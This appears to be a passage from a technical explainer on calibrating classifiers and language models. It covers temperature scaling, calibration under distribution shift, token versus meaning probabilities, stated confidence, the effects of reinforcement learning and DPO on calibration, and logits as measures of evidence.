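Guo and colleagues made this kind of correction popular in 2017. Small networks of the early 2000s had been well calibrated, but the larger ones of the 2010s were not. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, a five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9 per cent and a 110-layer network 16.5 per cent, although the larger network was more accurate. Overconfidence increased with depth and width, with weaker weight decay, and with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these were the causes. They also saw the log loss get worse late in training while accuracy improved, as in the experiment by Soudry and colleagues.

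Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. The network's weights stay fixed, and the analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. For the 200 predictions in the first table, the best T is about 1.71. It lowers the three confidences from 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.85, which reduces the ECE from 0.09 to about 0.01 without changing any answer.

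This worked about as well on real networks. The 110-layer network's ECE fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. A full matrix of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5 per cent. These results are good evidence that most of the error in these networks was in the overall scale of the logits.

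A single temperature can't correct every error. In the two-class case, a change of base rate adds a constant to the log-odds, as in the tumour example, and dividing the logit by a temperature can't remove that constant. Platt scaling, an older method, replaces the logit z with az + b, so it can correct for both a wrong scale and a wrong base rate.

Temperature scaling can also reverse which training method is better calibrated, so comparing methods before scaling can be misleading. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compared cross-entropy with evidential deep learning, a training method designed to express uncertainty. On one dataset, the evidential networks had the lower ECE before scaling (0.051 to 0.060, against 0.077 to 0.085 for cross-entropy). After each network was scaled with its own temperature, the cross-entropy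 networks had the lower ECE (0.025 to 0.031, against 0.039 to 0.044 for the evidential networks).

### Newer image models

Large networks are not always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. The best were vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions (small filters that scan the image). The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one network, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Longer training made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

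Some later models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so ConvNeXt's miscalibration was again mostly a problem of scale.

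The training recipe can make a network underconfident. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With two classes and a target of 0.95 instead of 1, the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.94, even for images whose label is certain. Minderer and colleagues suggest that this explains why one family of networks in their study was strongly underconfident, since it was the only family with that problem and the only one trained with label smoothing. They found that networks trained without label smoothing had the lowest calibration error once each network had its own temperature.

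### Calibration on other data

A temperature fitted to one set of cases may be wrong for another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 80 distortions, such as blur at several strengths, to the test images of two standard datasets. Temperature scaling worked well on clean or slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on distorted images, and five networks gave most of the gain. This fits the earlier argument for averaging over plausible weights, because networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on distorted ones. A later section covers inputs unlike anything in training.

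Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on the newer models. These models were underconfident, and distortion makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, so it initially reduced the ECE. The reduction came from two errors partly cancelling rather than from robustness. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images with temperature scaling removed the cancellation. For EVA, this raised the ECE at the two strongest levels of distortion by 0.018 and 0.034.

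Medical imaging carries a similar risk. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and used them on another. The ECE did not consistently improve, and confidence in wrong answers rose because the fitted temperatures were below 1. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.94 whether the answer is right or wrong.

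Calibration also depends on which labels the analyst counts as correct. If three of five annotators call a photo a shirt, a majority vote records "shirt" and drops the disagreement. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the share of annotators who chose each label. The temperatures fitted to majority labels did worse in all nine set-ups, with squared error higher by an average of 0.003 on images and 0.079 on text. Fitting to majority labels targets the probability that a label is the majority choice, while fitting to the shares targets the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give that label.

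### When a proper loss guarantees calibration

Logistic regression is not always well calibrated, even though it minimises log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the claim, made in the guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, that minimising log loss makes logistic regression well calibrated by default. In the counterexample, each input is one number x. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly from -3 to 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly from -1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below -1, 0.5 when x is between -1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

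Logistic regression can only fit a sigmoid, and the best one is close to 1/(1+exp(-1.45x)). When this sigmoid outputs 0.8, x is about 0.96 and the true probability is 0.5. A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.42 for the sigmoid, so minimising the loss produces the miscalibrated sigmoid.

Błasiok and colleagues also state that a model is calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower a strictly proper loss. This is because, as with the blurry photo, the loss over all the cases that share an output is lowest when that output equals the fraction of them with label 1. In the counterexample, changing every output between about 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and the rest to 0 or 1, lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to approximate calibration, where only smooth corrections are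 considered.

A sigmoid applied to a straight line can't make that correction, but a deep network could with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that well-trained networks are often calibrated because training has already made such easy reductions in loss. Those reductions must hold on new data, however, and the older image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. The explanation is plausible but unproven for real networks. It doesn't fit ConvNeXt well, because adjusting a single number removed most of that model's calibration error, which means training had missed a very easy reduction in loss.

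### Calibration and individual cases

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still give the wrong probability for individual cases. The forecaster who always states the base rate is the extreme example, but a network can do the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose that half of a set of images have a true probability of 0.9 of showing a shirt, and the other half 0.5. A network that outputs 0.7 for all of them is calibrated and has a perfect reliability diagram, but its probability is wrong for every image. It gives log-odds of 0.85 nats where the correct values are 2.20 and 0. Its log loss is 0.61 nats, against 0.51 for the exact probabilities, but nobody can know the second figure without calculating those probabilities.

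Dentelski (2026), in *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*, found a problem where this is possible. Quantum computers protect data by spreading it over many physical components and repeatedly measuring a set of checks. A decoder infers from the pattern of failed checks which of two outcomes has occurred. One decoder was a neural network that output a single logit. The other was a matching algorithm, which finds the most likely set of errors behind each outcome and uses the difference between the two as its log-odds.

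For the smallest code, Dentelski calculated the exact posterior for every pattern and compared it with the decoders' outputs on 57 million simulated runs. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior was 2.2 thousandths of a bit for the network, 17.0 for the version of the matching algorithm that accounts for related errors, and 28.5 for the standard version. The network chose the wrong outcome in 2.530 per cent of runs, compared with 2.513 per cent for the best possible decoder. This is unusually direct evidence that a trained logit can come close to the correct log-odds in individual cases.

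Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the training data. The network was trained on an equal mixture of five noise levels, with no input indicating which level applied, and the test used the highest. The same pattern justifies more confidence at lower noise levels, so even a perfectly trained network would have been overconfident in this test. The actual network's divergence from the exact posterior for the training mixture was only 0.66 thousandths of a bit. Multiplying every logit by 0.889 reduced its divergence from the test posterior from 2.2 to 0.79 thousandths of a bit.

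The exact calculation is impractical for larger codes, so Dentelski compared log losses instead. The entropy part of the expected log loss is the same for every decoder, so a difference in log loss is a difference in average divergence from the exact posterior. The network still had the lower log loss at the next size up, but the better matching algorithm had the lower loss at the two largest sizes. For the largest code, the log losses were 12.7 thousandths of a bit for matching and 17.0 for the network. These losses show which decoder is closer to the posterior but not how close either one is, and Dentelski could not tell whether the network had become worse with size or the matching algorithm better. Calibration would have revealed little about these differences, because the factor that best corrected the scale was between 0.92 and 1.04 for both decoders across all the larger codes.

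Most classifiers have no exact posterior to be compared with, and no rival that is known to be good. *Bag of Coins* (Aich, Aich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that judges a single prediction from its logits alone. The test compares the top logit with the logits of 100 randomly drawn rival classes and counts how often the top logit is larger. It then checks whether this rate is consistent with the top class's softmax probability p, on the premise that the two should be equal.

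The premise is mistaken because the softmax probability is the chance that the top class beats all its rivals at once when a certain kind of random noise is added to every logit. The chance of beating one rival is usually higher. With the earlier logits of 2.2 for "chicken", 1.0 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the softmax probability of "chicken" is 0.69, but its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival is 0.82.

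The published algorithm also adds no noise, so the top logit is the largest in all 100 comparisons, barring ties. The confidence score is therefore always 1 - p^100, which falls as the network becomes more confident: it is 0.99997 when p is 0.9, 0.63 when p is 0.99 and 0.10 when p is 0.999. Aich and colleagues report that using the score cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.02 for a vision transformer but raised it from 0.04 to 0.74 for an older type of network, and they conclude that the two designs represent uncertainty differently. The formula may explain both results more simply. If the transformer was nearly always right but underconfident, a score close to 1 for almost every image would look well calibrated, while an accurate network with p close to 1 would receive scores that were far too low.

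## What a language model's token probabilities are probabilities of

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A model with no other training is a base model. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, so the argument about the blurry photo applies, with the preceding text, or context, as the photo and the next token as its label. The best probability for the model to give a token is the fraction of times it follows that context in text like the training text.

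### The next token and the true claim

Suppose a question with a one-token answer appears 100 times in the training text, followed 60 times by a popular misconception and 40 times by the truth. The loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.6, which is correct as the probability that this token comes next. But the misconception is false every time, and more text of the same kind would only confirm the 0.6. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

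The probability also depends on clues in the context about who is writing. The right probability for the misconception might be 0.95 after "It is a myth that" and 0.05 in the middle of a textbook.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and people on 94 per cent. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if they had learned the false answers from their training text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better on these questions than the earlier GPT-3.5. Further training on human feedback improved it much more.

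A base model can also be calibrated and almost always wrong. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each date is then right as often as its probability implies, but a date sampled from the model is wrong 364 times out of 365.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general bound for arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong. The bound uses Turing's method for estimating the total probability of unseen items, which Good published in 1953. It also assumes that the model passes a weak calibration test, in which the strings it assigns a probability above a certain threshold must have about the same total probability under the model as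 in the text. Pretraining with cross-entropy tends to bring these two totals together. A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then fail the test.

### One answer in several wordings

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This is the probability of one exact string, but most answers can be worded in many ways.

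Suppose a model is asked which country in North America has the most people, and it gives "USA" 0.3, "United States" 0.3 and "Canada" 0.4. The most probable string is wrong, although sampling from the model would give the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and found it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when those were the options, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the options were "U.S. of A." and "Canada".

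In a multiple-choice test, competition between different wordings of the same answer can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows. If the test lists only "USA" and "Canada", the gap is 0.1 and the other strings total 0.3, so the competition can change the choice. If the two options instead had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the other strings would total only 0.1, which is too little to close the gap of 0.3.

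As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". Suppose "U.S. of A." has 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, while "Canada" has 0.4 and 0.01. The ratios are 200 and 40, so the rare wording now ranks first. For the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on another. The ratio ranks the options but is not a probability. If one answer really is more common than another, the division discards that information along with the effect of rare wording.

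Another remedy is to list the options in the prompt with letters and read the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on, so that each option is represented by a single token with no synonyms. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's largest base model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many kinds of question in this format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The letter probabilities compare the options with one another, so they don't show whether any single option would look correct by itself.

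### Probabilities of meanings

When a question has no list of options, there are several ways to get a probability for an answer, and they give the probabilities of different events. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Ninety answers state a misconception, 40 of them in the same words, and the other ten are correct. The table shows what each probability should be for the misconception in its most common wording, according to someone who knows the correct answer.

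| Number | Event | Right value |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | The model's next answer has exactly this wording | 0.4 |
| Meaning probability | The model's next answer has this meaning | 0.9 |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The model's next answer is correct | 0.1 |
| P(True) | This answer is correct | 0 |
| Stated confidence | This answer is correct | 0 |

The meaning probability is the sum of the probabilities of all strings s that express a meaning c:

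P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all s with meaning c

Nobody can list every string, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes how to estimate the entropy over meanings from samples. The analyst samples several answers, groups those that entail each other, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The entropy over these groups is called the semantic entropy. In the example with the USA and Canada, the entropy is 1.09 nats over strings and 0.67 nats over meanings, and the difference is uncertainty about wording alone.

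Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the AUROC averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings.

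Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. In one case the model sometimes gave a year and sometimes a full date in that year, and the method wrongly treated these as different answers. A more basic limitation is that the method measures only how consistent the answers are. The misconception in the table has a meaning probability of 0.9 and therefore low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

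### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). This is still the probability that a certain token comes next. But the token now stands for a verdict on the proposed answer, so its probability can match how often such answers are correct. The verdict is on what people generally accept as true, so P(True) can be high for a common misconception.

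When the model judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped more with short answers than with code and mathematics. In the later comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, but it seemed to improve with model size.

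P(IK) is a model's estimate, made before any answer is proposed, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in its training, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. Even a correct P(IK) need not measure knowledge. For example, if the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that guesses at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

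### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it as a percentage. If the model writes "90", the number is meant as a 0.9 probability that the answer is correct. The text "90" also has a token probability, perhaps 0.5, which is the chance that the model writes that number. The softmax doesn't make these two probabilities agree, so the only way to tell whether "90" should be read as 0.9 is to check whether about 90% of the answers given that number are correct.

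ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and measured the squared error of their stated confidence. A guesser who always states 25 per cent on four options would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The squared error includes refinement as well as calibration, so a good score doesn't prove that the numbers are calibrated. Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident on all four types of question.

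Newer models still overstate their confidence in some settings. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories as agents that answer questions. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Its stated confidence in these answers averaged 98.5, but only 82.9 per cent of them were correct. In a harder condition, 72 per cent of the wrong answers from all the models had a stated confidence above 80. This 72 per cent figure is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that was 95 per cent sure of every answer would make all its errors at 95.

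There is some evidence that models are becoming more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges of other texts, and found that the newer models' verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely. But two outputs of the same model can agree and both be wrong.

### How reinforcement learning changes the distribution

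After pretraining, developers usually train the model further, which is known as post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model produces responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. The reward may come from a network that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check that the answer is correct. A common version also penalises the model for moving away from the original. If π_ref(y | x) is the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the new one, training maximises

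average of r(x, y) - β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) - β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

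Taking logarithms gives

log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β - log Z(x)

The change in a response's log-probability therefore measures its reward, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. If two responses start with equal probability, β is 0.1 and their rewards differ by 0.2, the log-odds between them change by 0.2/0.1 = 2 nats. The response with the higher reward then has 88 per cent of their combined probability.

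The same formula can make a calibrated model overconfident. In a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, answer A might be correct for 60 per cent and answer B for the rest. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, again a gap of 0.2. The formula then raises the odds for A from 1.5 to 11.1, a probability of 0.92, although A is still correct only 60 per cent of the time.

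*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect. In the example, A would get a probability of 1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether r comes from human preferences or checks of correctness, and calls the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood". "Pseudo" is accurate because developers choose β, and halving it doubles every shift in log-odds without adding any information about the responses.

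### Reward scores as log-odds of preference

When the reward comes from human preferences, its scores have a probabilistic meaning of their own. People compare pairs of responses, and developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(x, y1) - r(x, y2))))

The probability that a person prefers the first response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' scores, so that difference is the log-odds of the preference. As with softmax logits, only differences between scores have a fixed meaning.

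A difference of 0.2 means that about 55 per cent of comparisons favour the first response. With β at 0.1, that slight preference produces the 88 per cent in the earlier example. The 55 per cent describes what people prefer and the 88 per cent describes what the model will write, so neither is the probability that the response is true.

Rafailov and colleagues combined the two formulas into direct preference optimization (DPO). The reward equals β times the change in log-probability, plus a constant for the prompt, so they can substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward network. The loss is still a cross-entropy, but its labels record which response a person preferred, so minimising it gives no reason to expect the model's probabilities to match how often tokens occur or how often answers are correct.

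### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known comparison of these probabilities before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often answers given those probabilities were correct, but the match was much less close after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in models trained on human feedback, though setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests.

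The formula for π* gives one possible explanation of why a temperature works. When two answers are close to even odds, rewarding correctness multiplies a calibrated model's log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β). With β at 0.1 the factor is 6, and dividing the log-odds of the 0.92 by 6 brings the probability back to 0.60. Training on preferences would have this effect only if people tended to prefer correct answers.

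Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that meaning was correct. In more than 650 experiments with models from several families, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident. In one family that allowed a direct comparison, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

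Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the result of Błasiok and colleagues about easy reductions in loss. If a base model gives its main answer a probability of 70 per cent but is right 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer less probable. It must start this adjustment at the first token, which requires information about which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected good calibration where a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They trained small add-ons to make this prediction, and the models whose add-ons predicted best were also better calibrated. Only part of the argument is fully proved. The argument also concerns the answers that appear in text, so it extends to true answers only where the text is mostly right, as it probably is for trivia but is not for the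 questions in *TruthfulQA*.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. Typically, the most common answer was almost always correct, even though only a modest majority of samples or fewer gave it. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the correct answer, 0.6 is far too low as the probability that the most common answer is correct, but exactly right as the probability that a single sample is correct.

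Post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions. ECE was higher after post-training for five models and lower for three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. These figures come from the probabilities of generated strings, which also reflect uncertainty about wording, so they don't directly contradict the results for meanings.

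Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning and reward for correct final answers, are overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. The model's average confidence on competition mathematics problems rose steadily, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even as its reasoning became more accurate. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in calibration and gives a theoretical explanation for it.

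When a model reasons before answering, the token probabilities of its final answer are also conditioned on that reasoning. The reasoning usually already contains the answer, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1. These probabilities then measure whether the answer follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that they had an expected calibration error of 0.36 on questions that the model answered correctly 63 per cent of the time.

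### Training with calibration rewards

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not train it to report doubt. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a guess always has a better expected score than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1-t) points for a mistake, which is nine points when t is 0.9. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p - (1-p)t/(1-t), which is positive only when p is above t.

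Damani and colleagues instead reward the stated confidence itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p - [(q-p)² + p(1-p)] = p² - (q-p)²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. Not every strictly proper score has this property. With the log loss in place of the squared error, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of at most 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026),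 Damani and colleagues tried rewards that a model could exploit but showed no concrete evidence of such exploitation on practical datasets.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. It was also tested on six other sets of questions. None of the training penalized the model for diverging from the original model.

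| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward lowered the ECE on the training task, but only because accuracy rose. An ECE of 0.37 with 63 per cent accuracy is what a model would get by stating 100 per cent confidence every time. On the other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose. The calibration reward almost eliminated the ECE on the training task but only halved it elsewhere, so the stated confidences still need checking on new kinds of question.

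Later work addresses practical difficulties with this kind of training. Reasoning models tend to state the same few high confidence numbers, so reinforcement learning rarely has others to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model beforehand to use a wider range, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a direct numerical output, which removes the randomness of sampling and allows ordinary gradient descent on the calibration loss. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses no separate confidence number. It rewards the model when agreement among its sampled answers matches their correctness, so that the probability of giving an answer better indicates the probability that the answer is right.

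## When a logit measures evidence, and which kind

After training, an output can estimate a posterior even if the separate terms in its logit have no clear meaning. But if the weights have the right values, each term measures an exact amount of evidence. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (McClelland, 2013) shows how to choose these values from known probabilities.

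### Weights set from known probabilities

In McClelland's construction, each output unit stands for one hypothesis h_i. Each input unit is 1 if the perceiver has observed a certain feature e_j, and 0 otherwise. The bias of an output unit is the log of the prior, and its weights are the logs of the feature probabilities:

b_i = log P(h_i), w_ij = log P(e_j | h_i)

The logit is then the sum over the observed features

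z_i = log P(h_i) + Σ_j log P(e_j | h_i)

If the features are conditionally independent given each hypothesis, exp(z_i) is the probability that hypothesis i is true and the features occur. The softmax divides this by its sum over all hypotheses, which is Bayes' rule, so its output is the exact posterior.

McClelland's example has three equally common letters made of straight strokes. A T has a top bar and a vertical middle line, a U has only a bottom bar, and an I has all three. (The U's sides don't matter here.) The perceiver gets each stroke wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Suppose the perceiver registers a top bar but no middle line or bottom bar.

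| Letter | Top bar present | Middle line absent | Bottom bar absent | Logit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | -4.20 | 0.905 |
| U | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | -7.14 | 0.048 |
| I | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | -7.14 | 0.048 |

A single weight in this network is the log of a probability, not a weight of evidence, so it is negative even when the feature fits the letter well. The evidence for T against U is the difference between their weights, which is +2.94 nats for the top bar, -2.94 for the missing middle line and +2.94 for the missing bottom bar. These add up to 2.94 nats, or odds of 19 to 1 for T. The first two observations provide no evidence for T against I, because both letters have those strokes, but the missing bottom bar again provides 2.94 nats.

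With only two hypotheses, a single sigmoid unit can use these differences directly. Its bias is the prior log-odds and each weight is the weight of evidence from one feature, as in Turing's sums.

McClelland gives "present" and "absent" separate input units, which are both 0 if something hides the stroke. Seeing that there is no bottom bar favours T by 2.94 nats over each of the other two letters. If the bottom of the letter is hidden, the bar contributes no evidence, and all three posteriors in this example are one third.

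The construction implies that each source of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the other sources. McClelland calls this logistic additivity and describes an experiment in which people tried to identify briefly displayed words after reading part of a sentence. The amount of context and the display time had additive effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. Conditionally independent evidence would produce this pattern, but so would any sigmoid of a weighted sum, whether or not its weights are correct.

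### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose T and U are the only candidates, both equally common, and the perceiver registers a top bar. The evidence for T is 2.94 nats and its posterior is 0.95. If two input units encode this one observation and each has a weight of 2.94, the evidence is counted twice, so the logit is 5.89 and the output rises to 0.997. This fails Turing's check that the average Bayes factor for a false hypothesis is 1. The doubled logit implies a factor of 361, which occurs for 5 per cent of U's, so the average is about 18.

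Training with cross-entropy would remove this error, because the loss is lowest when the two weights add up to 2.94. But they could be 1.47 each, 2.94 and 0, or 5 and -2.06. All these pairs give the same outputs as long as the two units agree, so neither weight shows how much evidence the top bar carries.

Partial correlation has a similar effect. Suppose a second sensor copies the first 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes its own reading, with the same error rate as the first. Either sensor alone carries 2.94 nats for or against T. Together they carry 3.04 nats when they agree and none when they disagree. If the inputs are +1 for a bar and -1 for no bar, the best weights are therefore 1.52 each. This is about half the evidence that a sensor carries alone, and far more than the 0.1 nats that the second sensor adds when it agrees with the first.

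A feature can get a large weight even if it provides no evidence on its own. For example, a sensor that measures only glare provides no evidence about the letter, but a network may give it a negative weight to remove the effect of glare on another sensor.

McClelland accepts that conditional independence is unlikely to hold exactly for natural images, and suggests treating strongly correlated elements as one. A trained network can also produce a correct total from correlated inputs, in which case the logit is the posterior log-odds, but its separate terms are not the weights of evidence of separate features.

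### Training a logit to be a log likelihood ratio

A developer can also arrange the training so that the whole logit measures evidence. Let π be the share of training examples with label 1. The best output under cross-entropy is P(1 | x), and Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the best logit:

z(x) = log [p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)] + log [π / (1-π)]

The first term is the weight of evidence that x provides for label 1. The second is an offset, the log-odds of the base rate in training. When the two classes are equally common, as in the tumour example, the offset is zero and the logit equals the weight of evidence. Otherwise, the developer can subtract the offset from the logit to get the weight of evidence.

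For example, a developer can train a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The real pairs are photos with their own captions, and the shuffled pairs combine each photo with a caption drawn at random. Photos and captions are individually as common in one set as in the other, so only the match between them provides evidence. With k shuffled pairs for each real one, the best logit is

z(photo, caption) = log [P(caption | photo) / P(caption)] - log k

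Suppose the captions are single words, and "dog" has a probability of 0.6 for a particular photo but 0.01 overall. The pair is 60 times as likely among real pairs as among shuffled ones, which is 4.09 nats of evidence. With nine shuffled pairs for each real one, the logit is 1.90 and the output is 0.87. This is the probability that the pair is real in that artificial mixture, while the probability that "dog" is the right caption for the photo is still 0.6.

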